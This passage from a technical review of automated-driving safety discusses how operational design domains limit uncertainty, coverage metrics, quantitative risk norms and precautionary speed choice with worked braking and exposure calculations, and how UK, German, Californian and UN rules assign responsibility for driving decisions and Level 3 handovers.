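Junietz and colleagues concluded that developers cannot prove statistically, before selling vehicles, that they meet any of the limits the paper proposes. They pointed to aviation, where each new generation of airliner at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. One of their suggestions is to sell few vehicles at first and monitor them closely. This limits the total harm if the system is worse than expected, but each user still faces the same unknown risk.

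### Excluding snow and excluding people

A restriction affects environmental uncertainty and interaction uncertainty differently. These are the two areas in which the 2025 review rated the ODD worst. Environmental uncertainty is the simpler case. If the ODD excludes snow and the car reliably stays out of it, the developer does not have to show how the car drives on it. The car still needs to recognise when snow starts to fall and stop safely, but that is a much smaller task than driving on snow.

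Excluding pedestrians by choosing motorways has a weaker effect. Because of cases like the stranded driver on the hard shoulder, the developer has to keep pedestrians in the analysis and estimate how often they appear. Other drivers are an even harder problem, because no ordinary ODD excludes them. Some limits affect both kinds of uncertainty:

| Limit | Unknowns about the environment | Unknowns about other people |
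|---|---|---|
| No snow | Snow drops out of the analysis | Drivers still cut in and brake suddenly |
| Motorways only | The road layout varies much less | Pedestrians become rare, but merging drivers remain |
| Barrier between directions | One feature of the road becomes fixed | Oncoming cars become rare, but a wrong-way driver can still appear |
| At most 80 km/h | Sensors have more time to detect obstacles | The car has more time to respond, but more drivers overtake it |

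The last row shows why interaction uncertainty is difficult to calculate. Old weather records remain useful because an automated car does not affect the weather. But drivers may respond to a slow, cautious car by overtaking it and cutting in closely, so recordings of how people drive around other people may be poor evidence of how they will drive around the ADS, even on the same road and in the same weather.

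Zhang and colleagues would include some of this behaviour in the ODD. They hold that the ADS must tolerate a certain level of misbehaviour by others, and that failing to do so is a design fault. If another driver's behaviour goes beyond the ODD and causes a safety problem, they count it as a hazardous ODD exit, meaning that the vehicle is no longer in conditions its ODD covers. For instance, an ADS might have to cope with a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but not with one that deliberately rams it.

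A developer who writes such a limit cannot make other road users obey it. A car can stay out of a snowstorm, but it may have no time to avoid a driver who swerves across two lanes. Zhang and colleagues consider proposals to define and limit how road users behave promising in the long term, but hard to achieve while human drivers share the road. For now, a developer can record its assumptions about other people in a separate behaviour specification. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) treats this specification, the ODD and a list of the skills the vehicle needs as together a way to capture key assumptions about the open world.

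The review's low ratings did not establish how much uncertainty a restriction removes. A restriction can remove a great deal of uncertainty about weather and roads, and maps and weather records can show some of the effect. It usually removes less uncertainty about other people's behavior, and much of the evidence has to come from observing their encounters with the vehicle.

### The boundary is uncertain too

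Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* that even a carefully written ODD rests on assumptions that may be false. Public traffic is an open world, in which almost anything can happen at any time. Engineers cannot specify a response to everything, so they write an ODD, decide which objects and events the vehicle must handle inside it, and treat the result as a closed world.

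Suppose engineers decide that a car need not recognise horses because its ODD contains only fenced motorways. A lorry then breaks the fence, and a horse walks through the gap. The map still shows a motorway, and every written condition holds. The developer knows exactly where the ODD's limits are but was wrong about what could happen inside them.

Nolte and colleagues accept that a smaller ODD reduces this risk, but argue that no ODD can eliminate it, except perhaps with a design so cautious that it would compromise mobility. For example, a car would be of little use on a motorway if it slowed down whenever a horse could conceivably appear.

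They also argue that a more complex ODD can bring back the explosion of possible scenarios, and with it the doubt about whether the specification and the tests are complete. In the earlier count, letting one of the six fixed conditions take all four values again raises the number of combinations from 256 to 1,024, and letting three of them vary raises it to 16,384. A developer who wants to sell a more useful feature will often want these extensions.

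Nolte and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often assumptions about the boundary fail, but others share their concern. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that completely defining a complex open-world setting could be intractable, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no method that defines an ODD completely. They note that the line between a design fault and an exit from the ODD may be vague as a result, which is why the horse could count as either.

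Because the boundary is uncertain, Nolte and colleagues add that the vehicle must be able to judge how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them.

### What coverage figures measure

Researchers have tried to measure how much of an ODD a set of tests or recordings covers. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) proposes two types of measure. Type I compares the scenarios with the ODD and shows which relevant details of the ODD no scenario covers. Type II compares the scenarios with the driving data and shows which recorded details fit none of the scenarios.

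A developer needs both measures. If all the recordings come from sunny weekdays, the scenarios may describe every recording and still omit rain, which only the type I measure would reveal. If a recording contains a mattress on the road and the catalogue has no scenario for lost loads, the type II measure can expose the gap. It can therefore help find conditions missing from a taxonomy, but only those a camera has already recorded. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) instead uses formal descriptions to identify combinations that could occur but that nobody has yet observed.

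Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these ideas without settling on one measure. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a measure similar to type I that counts how many instances of a given road context the training data contain. A developer could use it to discover that a route planner's training data include hundreds of ordinary junctions but hardly any with a tram line. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (February 2026) still described a large and varied literature, with approaches ranging from systematically exploring scenario parameters to grouping recorded journeys by the vehicles' paths.

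Some "ODD coverage" scores rate testing tools rather than vehicles. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, rates tools that generate test scenarios. Its ODD Coverage Score averages six ratings, each between 0.10 and 1.00, and multiplies the result by 100. The ratings cover road types, vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, road topology, interactions, the user's control over scenarios, and regional traffic rules. A tool with full marks in five of these and the lowest mark for vulnerable road users would still score 85. The score may help an engineer choose a tool, but it cannot show that a car is safe around pedestrians.

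There is also no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* notes that full coverage is not always practical or necessary, and leaves for future work how to set suitable thresholds and quantify completeness.

Even a high coverage figure can be misleading if it gives every combination equal weight. Suppose tests cover 230 of the 256 combinations in the earlier example, or 90 per cent, and the other 26 make up only 1 per cent of driving time. Weighted by time, coverage rises to 99 per cent. But if harm occurs 100 times as often per hour in the untested combinations as in the rest, they account for about half of the harm. An assessor should therefore ask for both percentages and a list of the untested combinations.

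## Deciding which tactical decisions the limits can settle

Even if a developer tests every combination of road, weather and traffic in an ODD, the vehicle must still choose how to drive in each one. On a dry motorway in daylight, it could follow a lorry with a gap of one second or three, and the ODD would permit both. Tactical responsibility is the duty to make such choices safely, while legal liability for them is a separate question. A developer can settle some of these choices in advance with written limits, but many depend on conditions that change from moment to moment.

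### From a braking function to a whole journey

When a human drives, each electronic function in the car performs a bounded task. The brakes must slow the car by a certain amount when the driver presses the pedal, and an engineer can check this on a test track. The driver decides when to brake, how fast to enter a bend and how much room to leave.

An ADS makes tactical decisions itself. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that its developer therefore promises something closer to "drive safely from point A to B" than a certain braking capability, and that this promise covers other road users as well as the passengers. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), on choosing test scenarios for cities, attributes the basic difficulty of proving an ADS safe to this transfer of responsibility from driver to vehicle.

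It is hard to define when a car has broken such a promise. A developer could write rules such as "never exceed the speed limit", but Warg and colleagues point out that a rule like this may make a car seem safe without reducing accidents, and that it would be hard to prove a list of rules complete. In the project's final report, Warg requires the ADS to safely handle every traffic scenario possible within its use cases, including those that nobody identified beforehand.

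Specifying an ADS to "drive safely from A to B" has an advantage over specifying a narrower function such as automatic emergency braking. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car with automatic emergency braking while a heavy lorry is close behind. If the system brakes hard, the lorry may hit the car, and if it does not, the car may hit the pedestrian. Warg and colleagues see no obvious way to specify a safe braking function for this case. An ADS could have slowed down earlier or let the lorry pass. They conclude that an ADS with the broader specification is safe by definition, so engineers need to analyse only departures from the specification. The developer still has to show that the real vehicle meets it.

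### What a motorway ODD removes, bounds and leaves open

The motorway feature specified earlier, with its speed cap of 100 km/h, shows how far an ODD can go:

| Tactical decision | Effect of the ODD | Why |
|---|---|---|
| When to turn left across oncoming traffic | Removes it | Motorways have no such turns |
| Whether to overtake in the oncoming lane | Removes it | A barrier or central reservation separates the directions |
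| How fast to drive at most | Bounds it | The cap is 100 km/h, or 80 km/h when rain exceeds 1 mm/h |
| Whether to drive on as rain gets heavier | Bounds it | The ODD ends at 2.5 mm/h, but the car may slow down or hand over sooner |
| How large a gap to leave | Leaves it open | The right gap depends on speed, brakes and the vehicle ahead |
| When to change lane | Leaves it open | It depends on what nearby drivers are doing |
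| How fast to pass a hazard | Leaves it open | The hazard may appear without warning |

Limits help most when they remove a decision. A speed cap helps less, because the car still has to choose a speed below it. A cap that allows 100 km/h on an empty road also allows it beside a broken-down car whose driver is climbing out. The developer could lower the cap to a speed safe beside the broken-down car, but then the feature would hold up traffic everywhere else.

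Putting the open decisions into the ODD too, for example by requiring a gap of at least two seconds, would repeat the "no pedestrians" mistake. If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead at 100 km/h, the gap drops to about half a second, and the car is outside its ODD just when it most needs to respond well. A minimum gap makes more sense as a rule for how the car should drive, including how quickly it should restore the gap after a cut-in.

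*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) quotes J3016, which classes manoeuvre planning as tactical but object detection and response as both operational and tactical. When a lorry's brake lights come on, for instance, the decision to ease off early is tactical, and holding the chosen deceleration is operational.

### Why the standard hazard analysis breaks down

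ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic functions in road vehicles. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the ways a function could fail and the situations where a failure could cause an accident. For each combination, they rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in that situation, and how well the people involved could avoid the accident. If the risk is too high, they assign a safety integrity level and write a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the vehicle. The rest of the safety work depends on these goals being complete.

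Warg and colleagues give four reasons why this method does not suit an ADS, and the most important here concerns exposure. With a human driver, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics about how people use their cars, because the function they are analysing does not affect those statistics. With an ADS, exposure depends on the vehicle's own earlier decisions. To estimate how often the car will need to brake hard, an engineer has to know how large a gap it leaves. But the analysis is supposed to guide the choice of that gap, so the reasoning risks becoming circular.

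*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises the same objection to an earlier risk model, which multiplied exposure, severity and controllability. It notes that exposure to a class of scenarios cannot be independent of the ADS. (SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.)

The number of situations is another problem. Drivers expect a conventional function to do only a few things, so engineers can list the situations that matter. Warg and colleagues consider the number of such situations virtually infinite for an ADS unless its ODD is very limited.

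The method also assigns each situation one frequency for all places and times, even though snow is common in January and absent in July, and people run into the road far more often on some streets than on others. If engineers choose one cautious figure, the car may have to drive in July as if snow were likely. Warg and colleagues would rather let the ADS use current information about the place and season.

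Their remaining reason is that engineers can no longer separate a hazard from the situation around it. Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard for a human driver, who expects the car to slow much faster in an emergency, but an ADS that knows about the fault can drive more slowly.

### One speed limit, two sets of brakes

Suppose a car can see that the road is clear for a distance *d*. It takes a time *t* to start braking and then slows at a constant rate *a*. To stop within *d* from a speed *v*, it needs

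*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed that allows a stop:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

With 80 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.5 seconds and healthy brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is −4 + √1,296 = 32 m/s, or about 115 km/h. With the fault, it is −2 + √644 ≈ 23.4 m/s, or 84 km/h. The motorway feature's cap of 100 km/h is therefore safe only with healthy brakes. At 100 km/h, the car with the fault needs 110 metres to stop and would hit a stationary lorry 80 metres away at about 56 km/h.

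The clear view matters as much as the brakes:

| Clear view | Highest safe speed at 8 m/s² | Highest safe speed at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 78 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 80 m | 115 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 120 m | 144 km/h | 105 km/h |

The feature's 300-metre visibility limit covers only fog and other things in the air, so it does not solve this problem. On a clear day, a noise barrier on a bend can hide everything more than 80 metres ahead.

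A developer who wanted to settle the speed limit in the ODD would have three options, all unattractive. A cap of 58 km/h would cover every case in the table, but few people would want to use the feature on a motorway. Excluding weak brakes would force the car to end its trip whenever its brakes deteriorated, even if it could safely continue at a lower speed. Writing the formula into the ODD would require the car to calculate its own limit continuously from its brakes and its view, so it would still be making a tactical decision.

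Warg and colleagues would leave the decision to the car and have it adapt its driving to its current braking capability. This works only if the car detects that its brakes are weak. If it registers them as working normally, it will enter the bend at 100 km/h. The information about the brakes therefore has to be as trustworthy as the decisions that depend on it. One of the research questions in the project's final report, by Warg, is how to determine the vehicle's current capability while driving.

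The car's driving style also affects how much the fault matters. Warg and colleagues suggest that an ADS told to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable should very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s². A developer could therefore rely more on anticipation and less on emergency braking.

A car that can stop within its clear view can still hit someone who enters the road much closer to it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. With fully working brakes and the same delay, a car at 50 km/h stops after 19 metres, but at 60 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. If people could appear 5 metres ahead, the car would have to stay below 21 km/h to stop in time. No useful speed rules out every such collision, so the developer needs to decide how rare collisions must be.

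### A budget for harm

The quantitative risk norm proposed by Warg and colleagues sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm. Their example has three classes for injuries and three for lesser consequences, such as damaged bodywork or a scare that makes someone else brake hard. The developer then sorts all possible incidents into types and estimates how much each type contributes to each class. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the frequency with which incidents of type *k* cause harm in class *j*, and *F*(*j*) is the maximum for that class, the norm requires

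*f*(*j*, 1) + *f*(*j*, 2) + … + *f*(*j*, *n*) < *F*(*j*) for every class *j*

Warg and colleagues illustrate the incident types with examples involving vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. One type is a near miss, in which the car comes within a metre of the person at more than 10 km/h. Two others are collisions, one at less than 10 km/h and one at between 10 and 70 km/h. In their invented figures, 70 per cent of the slower collisions cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones.

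Suppose the norm allows fewer than 4 moderate injuries per million hours. Slow collisions happen 10 times per million hours and cause 3 moderate injuries. Faster collisions happen 4 times per million hours, and half of them cause a moderate injury, which adds 2 more. The total of 5 is over the limit. The developer could meet the norm by reducing slow collisions to fewer than 6.7 per million hours, reducing faster ones to fewer than 2, or reducing both by smaller amounts.

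Each incident type becomes one safety goal, such as keeping low-speed collisions with vulnerable road users below a stated frequency. The goal applies whether a collision results from a software error, a broken part or a camera that cannot see well enough. It does not specify how the car should meet it, so the developer can choose between better sensors and larger margins.

Because the types cover every conceivable incident, the list of goals is complete even if the list of causes is not. A collision with a mattress counts as a collision with an object, even if nobody anticipated mattresses. This improves on a hazard list, but only to a limited extent, because the developer still needs evidence that such collisions are rare enough. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity moves to the design stage, where engineers still have to analyse scenarios and failures. They also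 find it harder to define the incidents that a car causes between other road users.

The ODD still determines where the claim applies. Warg and colleagues use one norm for the whole safety case, and it must hold throughout the ODD, wherever, whenever and however people use the feature. On a strict reading, a customer who drives only in the heaviest permitted rain is entitled to the same protection as one who drives only in sunshine, so a good average across the fleet would not be enough. If the developer cannot produce the evidence for heavy rain, it can lower the rain limit and make a smaller claim.

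Warg and colleagues expect the norm to be controversial because it openly states how many people a system may kill or injure per hour of driving. They reply that existing standards also accept some harm, only less visibly. They do not propose actual limits, and they consider what is safe enough for an ADS an open question.

An explicit risk budget can be awkward under German law. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that several paragraphs of Germany's regulation on automated vehicles demand operation free of hazards. Taken literally, this would prohibit the vehicles altogether, because some risk always remains. Yet the regulation also calls for test cases that can show that automated vehicles are safer than human-driven ones, a requirement that a developer with a risk norm could try to meet.

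A budget can also hide who suffers the harm. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including having a lower total risk than human driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. Warg and colleagues write that it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the tolerated deaths to collisions with children because children are harder to avoid. The inequality would still permit this, since it limits only the total in each class. To prevent it, a developer would have to add separate limits for particular groups.

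### Choosing a speed from the budget

In precautionary safety, the developer chooses the car's speeds and margins in advance so that expected harm, including harm from rare events, stays within the norm. Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström set out the method in 2021, and Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) explain it with an example about pedestrians in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*.

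The ODD in the example allows speeds up to 70 km/h on urban roads and 100 km/h on highways. The norm, which draws on Swedish accident data, allows one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours of driving. The allowed rate falls tenfold for each further 10 km/h of impact speed, down to one impact above 40 km/h per billion hours. Krook and colleagues assume that a pedestrian appears in the car's way once every 10,000 hours on urban roads where traffic moves at 70 km/h, and once every 10 million hours on highways at 100 km/h.

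Let *E* be the average number of hours between such encounters, and *P* the probability that an encounter ends in an impact of a given severity. The average time between those impacts is *E*/*P*, which must be at least as long as the norm requires. Developers can estimate *P* by simulating how well the car's emergency system brakes from different speeds.

In the example, a car travelling at 60 km/h on the urban road has a 5 per cent probability of hitting the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h. This gives 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours between such impacts, but the norm requires 1,000,000. The car is therefore not allowed to drive at 60 km/h there, although the ODD permits 70. To drive at 70 km/h, it would have to reduce the probability of such an impact to 1 per cent or less.

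The same figures give the largest share of encounters that may end in each kind of impact:

| Impact speed | Required hours between impacts | Urban road at 70 km/h | Highway at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 | 10% | No limit |
| 10–20 km/h | 1,000,000 | 1% | No limit |
| 20–30 km/h | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | No limit |
| 30–40 km/h | 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Above 40 km/h | 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

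"No limit" means that pedestrians are so rare on the highway that the car would meet that part of the norm even if every encounter ended in such an impact. For impacts above 40 km/h, restricting the car to highways makes its requirement a thousand times looser. A developer can therefore meet the norm by relying more on the restriction or more on the driving style. The result is only as accurate as the assumed exposure. If pedestrians appeared on the highway once every million hours, the car could hit at most 0.1 per cent of them at more than 40 km/h.

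Developers rarely know such rates exactly. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) therefore derives the safe speed from statistical confidence limits on exposure and perception failures, rather than from best estimates. The car starts slowly and may drive faster as field data accumulate. With 300,000 hours of recordings without a pedestrian instead of 30,000, a developer could claim an exposure of one per 100,000 hours instead of one per 10,000, and the permitted share of impacts at 10 to 20 km/h would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. The car with a 5 per cent probability would then pass that part of the test at 60 km/h.

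A speed that is good for pedestrians may be bad for other road users. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) address this in the latest version of the method, described in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*. They simulate a case that resembles the emergency-braking dilemma, with a jaywalking pedestrian in front of the car and another vehicle behind it. Their framework constrains both tactical and operational decisions and can adjust these constraints to the situation while the car is driving. They report safety benefits from using several levels of injury risk, but the evidence so far comes from simulation.

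### When new tactics change the data

The main weakness of precautionary safety is that exposure depends on tactics, which was also the problem with the standard hazard analysis. Suppose slowing to 50 km/h on the urban road reduces the probability of an impact at 10 to 20 km/h to 0.8 per cent. If a pedestrian steps out every 10,000 hours, such an impact would happen once in 1.25 million hours, which meets the norm. But if people see that the car is slower and step out twice as often, the interval falls to 625,000 hours, which does not meet it.

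Gyllenhammar and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the method, raise this objection in their supplement to the 2025 review. They say that exposure rates are central to the method, and that it is unclear how well the method would work for a new software version without considerable driving data from that version. They therefore mark the effect of tactical decisions on precautionary safety as "unclear" in their table of research gaps.

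The difficulty is greatest before launch. The developer must put a version of the car on the road to learn how people will react to it, but the safety case is supposed to come first. A cautious developer could assume a much higher exposure than recordings of human driving suggest, then relax the assumption as data arrive. The car would be slower at first, and the supplement accepts that the method may initially reduce performance. Even then, an update that changed how the car follows or overtakes could make the older data unrepresentative.

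Krook and colleagues offer a partial solution using mathematical proof. They state explicit assumptions about the car and its surroundings, namely that pedestrians move no faster than a certain speed, that the sensors locate them within a certain error, and that the car slows about as much as the software requests. If a proof shows that no collision can occur while all the assumptions hold, engineers only have to show that the assumptions fail rarely enough. In the example, the permitted probability of failure is 1 per cent, which they divide between sensing, planning and acting.

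An engineer can then test much of the sensing on existing recordings, which stay useful after an update to the planning software as long as the people in them behave as the proof assumes. But Krook and colleagues give no evidence for the assumption about pedestrians, and they still calculate the permitted 1 per cent from an exposure rate. The proof therefore reduces the new driving data that each update requires, but it does not remove the dependence on how people respond to the car.

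Many of the people who developed the risk norm and precautionary safety have worked at Zenseact or its predecessor, Zenuity. The published examples use illustrative or simulated figures. In 2025, Gyllenhammar and colleagues based a safety argument on these methods, but in his thesis he still describes several questions about the approach as open.

### Why scenario tests can miss good and bad tactics

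Scenario testing has a similar weakness. *A Needle in a Haystack* explains that the approach relies on the expectation that testing only relevant scenarios saves effort. But a car may avoid a staged situation, so the 2025 review calls tactical responsibility a "fundamental challenge" for scenario tests.

Suppose a tester stages close cut-ins to test two cars. Car A crashes in 10 per cent of them and car B in 1 per cent, so B looks ten times safer. But on the road, A leaves long gaps and slows near slip roads, so it meets such a cut-in once every 10,000 hours. B drives close to other vehicles and meets one every 100 hours. A then crashes once in 100,000 hours and B once in 10,000, which makes B ten times more dangerous.

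*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) weights the crash probability and consequences in each scenario by exposure to that scenario. This would rank the two cars correctly if the tester measured exposure separately for each car. Using a single exposure figure taken from human drivers would repeat the mistake.

A car that avoids one situation may create another. If car A moved into the left lane to avoid merging traffic, it would meet fewer cut-ins but more fast drivers coming up behind. A catalogue built around cut-ins might not include scenarios with fast approaches from behind.

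Bad tactical decisions can be just as hard to find, because their effects may appear much later. Krook and colleagues describe a car that decides to pass a pedestrian standing too close to the road. Once it has committed to passing, it can no longer stop in time if the pedestrian steps out. Nobody will notice the error unless that happens, which might be seconds or minutes after the decision. A test that begins when the pedestrian steps out measures only the emergency braking, and a test in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement may end without any sign of a fault.

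Testers can address part of this by starting the test earlier and letting the car choose how it approaches. Gyllenhammar and colleagues still consider scenario tests an efficient way to check how a complex system copes when part of it degrades. For example, a tester could limit the braking to 4 m/s² and place a stationary lorry beyond a bend with 80 metres of clear view. The car would have to slow to 84 km/h before the lorry came into sight, so a test that began with the lorry in view would start too late to check that decision.

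## Who answers for driving decisions inside and outside the domain

If a car passes a pedestrian too closely and hits them, a human driver would usually be at fault. When an ADS is driving, fault depends on which duty someone neglected: choosing the limits of the ODD, driving safely within them, or acting when the vehicle reaches them.

### Who holds each duty

| Duty | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4, nobody at the wheel |
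|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the limits | Manufacturer writes them, but the driver decides where to use the feature | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, though the operator may narrow them |
| Driving within them | Person in the driving seat | Manufacturer, through the ADS | Manufacturer, through the ADS |
| Acting when the vehicle reaches them | Person in the driving seat | ADS asks for a takeover and keeps driving, the person takes over, and the ADS stops the car if nobody does | ADS stops the vehicle, and the operator deals with it afterwards |

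With a Level 2 feature, the human is still driving, so the feature is not an ADS, however well it steers. Under the UN's rules on driver control assistance, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre. The rules rely on the driver to compensate if the system does not follow a country's traffic laws. They also warn that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it improves, and may mistake it for full automation.

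A remote supervisor's duties can differ between services. A supervisor who steers a vehicle from a control room makes its tactical decisions, while one who only confirms that it may go round a parked van contributes to a single decision, which the ADS must still carry out safely. The company that runs the service, called the operator, should answer for having enough supervisors and training them. In a robotaxi service, the operator may also be the developer.

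The table allocates tactical responsibility. A legal system may allocate fines, criminal charges and compensation differently.

### What the limits do in law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the ODD part of the definition of a self-driving vehicle. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally", and the government judges this against the location and circumstances of the intended trip. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that each authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances, how the user switches the feature on and off, and whether it needs a person in charge. The same car could therefore legally count as self-driving on a motorway but not in a nearby village.

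PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a road safety charity, describes who is responsible for what. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the vehicle in automated mode. The user-in-charge, who sits where they could take control, remains responsible for maintenance and for taking over on request, but not for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle can drive the whole journey without a user-in-charge, a no-user-in-charge operator oversees everything other than the driving.

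Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. This immunity covers the use of signals and lights but not the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge could still be guilty of an offence. It can also protect someone who has just taken over, if the problem began while the system was driving and they have since driven to the standard of a careful and competent driver. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that an automated vehicle causes and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

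The immunity sections did not take effect when the Act became law. In a summary updated in September 2026 for the website Net Zero Compare, Carrilho reports that full implementation still needs secondary legislation and that the government is aiming for 2027.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles without a driver to operate in a defined area of public road that the competent authority has approved. The vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the edge of that area. A human technical supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but does not drive it. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, is liable to victims regardless of fault, so a victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was inside its approved area. The boundary matters more for whether the trip was lawful and who ultimately pays.

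From July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice depends on the traffic violation, so police can issue one to the manufacturer of a car that runs a red light even if the car is well inside its ODD. Under the state's deployment rules, manufacturers seeking a permit have had to disclose the ODD and certify that their vehicles cannot operate autonomously outside it. A car that does so calls that certification into question, even if it breaks no traffic law.

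The UN's regulations govern whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle, and leave each country to decide who pays after a crash. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature. It restricts the system to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, a domain close to that of the invented motorway feature. The speed cap was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. While the system is on, it must perform the driving task and follow traffic rules. It must also record when it was active and when it issued a takeover request, which can help a court establish whether the system or the driver was driving at the time of a crash.

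The newer global rules cover automated driving much more broadly. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, they do not cover assisted systems, and a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. Countries in one of the two underlying agreements will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China backed the same rules under the other agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

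Under the January 2026 draft, an active ADS must perform all the tactical and operational functions of driving at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls this standard a central principle. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests. This gives the manufacturer more freedom to set the system's limits, but requires it to justify them with evidence before and after launch.

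Some situations need a person even when the road and weather are within the limits. In April 2026 the UK proposed wording on how an ADS should respond to police and other road safety agents, who might tell it to pull over or avoid a road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would let some features hand control to a fallback user, and manufacturers could also use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive. A manufacturer that sells a car with no fallback user would have to plan for one of the other two options.

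### A Level 3 handover, moment by moment

Suppose the invented motorway feature is driving at 100 km/h while a commuter reads. The map shows planned roadworks ahead, which are outside the ODD, so the car has to hand over. Under Regulation 157, the system normally waits at least ten seconds after its request before it begins a stop. This gives the following sequence:

| Time | What happens | Who is driving | Who answers for what |
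|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The commuter reads | ADS | Manufacturer for the driving, commuter for staying able to respond |
| 0 seconds | The car asks the commuter to take over | ADS | Manufacturer for asking early enough |
| 6 seconds, if the commuter responds | The commuter takes the wheel and the car confirms the change | Commuter | Commuter for the driving, but not for a danger that the ADS has just created |
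| 10 seconds, if the commuter does not respond | The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes | ADS | Manufacturer for a safe stop, commuter for failing to respond |
| 17 seconds | The car stands still in its lane | Nobody | Possibly both, if another vehicle hits it |

The car covers 278 metres in the first ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it takes another seven seconds and about 96 metres to stop. It therefore has to make its request about 375 metres before the roadworks to stop inside its ODD.

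If the roadworks are not on the map and the car first recognises the cones at 150 metres, it has about five seconds before it reaches them, which is too short to wait for the commuter. It needs about 110 metres to stop with the same gentle braking, so it has to start slowing down while it asks the commuter to take over. If the manufacturer treated its duty as over once the car recognised the cones, the car would have no driver for those five seconds. However the car detects that it is about to leave its ODD, the ADS has to keep driving until somebody has taken over.

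When the commuter does not respond, the party responsible for the car's tactical decisions may not be the one who is legally liable. The ADS is still steering and braking, so its manufacturer must ensure that it stops the car as safely as it can. But under the UK scheme, the user's immunity does not cover what happens after the time for taking over runs out, so the commuter could be prosecuted over a car they were not driving. Whether this is fair depends largely on why they did not respond, because a commuter who fell asleep neglected a duty but one who had a stroke did not.

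The Swedish ESPLANADE project also studied how such handovers go wrong. Warg divides the safety problem into driving by the ADS, driving by the human and the transitions between them, and requires the transition to tolerate any reasonable human mistake. The project looked at Levels 4 and 5, but all three transition hazards it identified can also occur at Level 3.

The first hazard is mode confusion, in which the human's belief about who is driving doesn't match the ADS's mode. If the commuter rests a hand on the wheel while reaching for a cup and the car registers this as a takeover, it may stop steering with nobody in control. The second is an unfair transition, in which the human or the ADS has to take control without being ready. This can happen to the ADS if the user switches it on just before an icy bridge, so in the project's lorry example it checks that it can cope before accepting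 control. The third is getting stuck in a transition, where the human and the ADS keep trying to complete the exchange for so long that the driving gets worse.

To find such faults, engineers write out the proposed handover as a sequence of messages between the human and the vehicle, including possible delays. They then trace what would happen if a step failed, and look for component faults and human errors that could cause the failure. If the remaining risk is too high, they redesign the displays and controls. In the example with the cup, they might require the driver to hold the wheel and press a button before the car gives up control. If the commuter were later blamed for a misunderstanding, a court could ask whether the manufacturer had done this analysis.

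### A limit in the manual and a limit in the software

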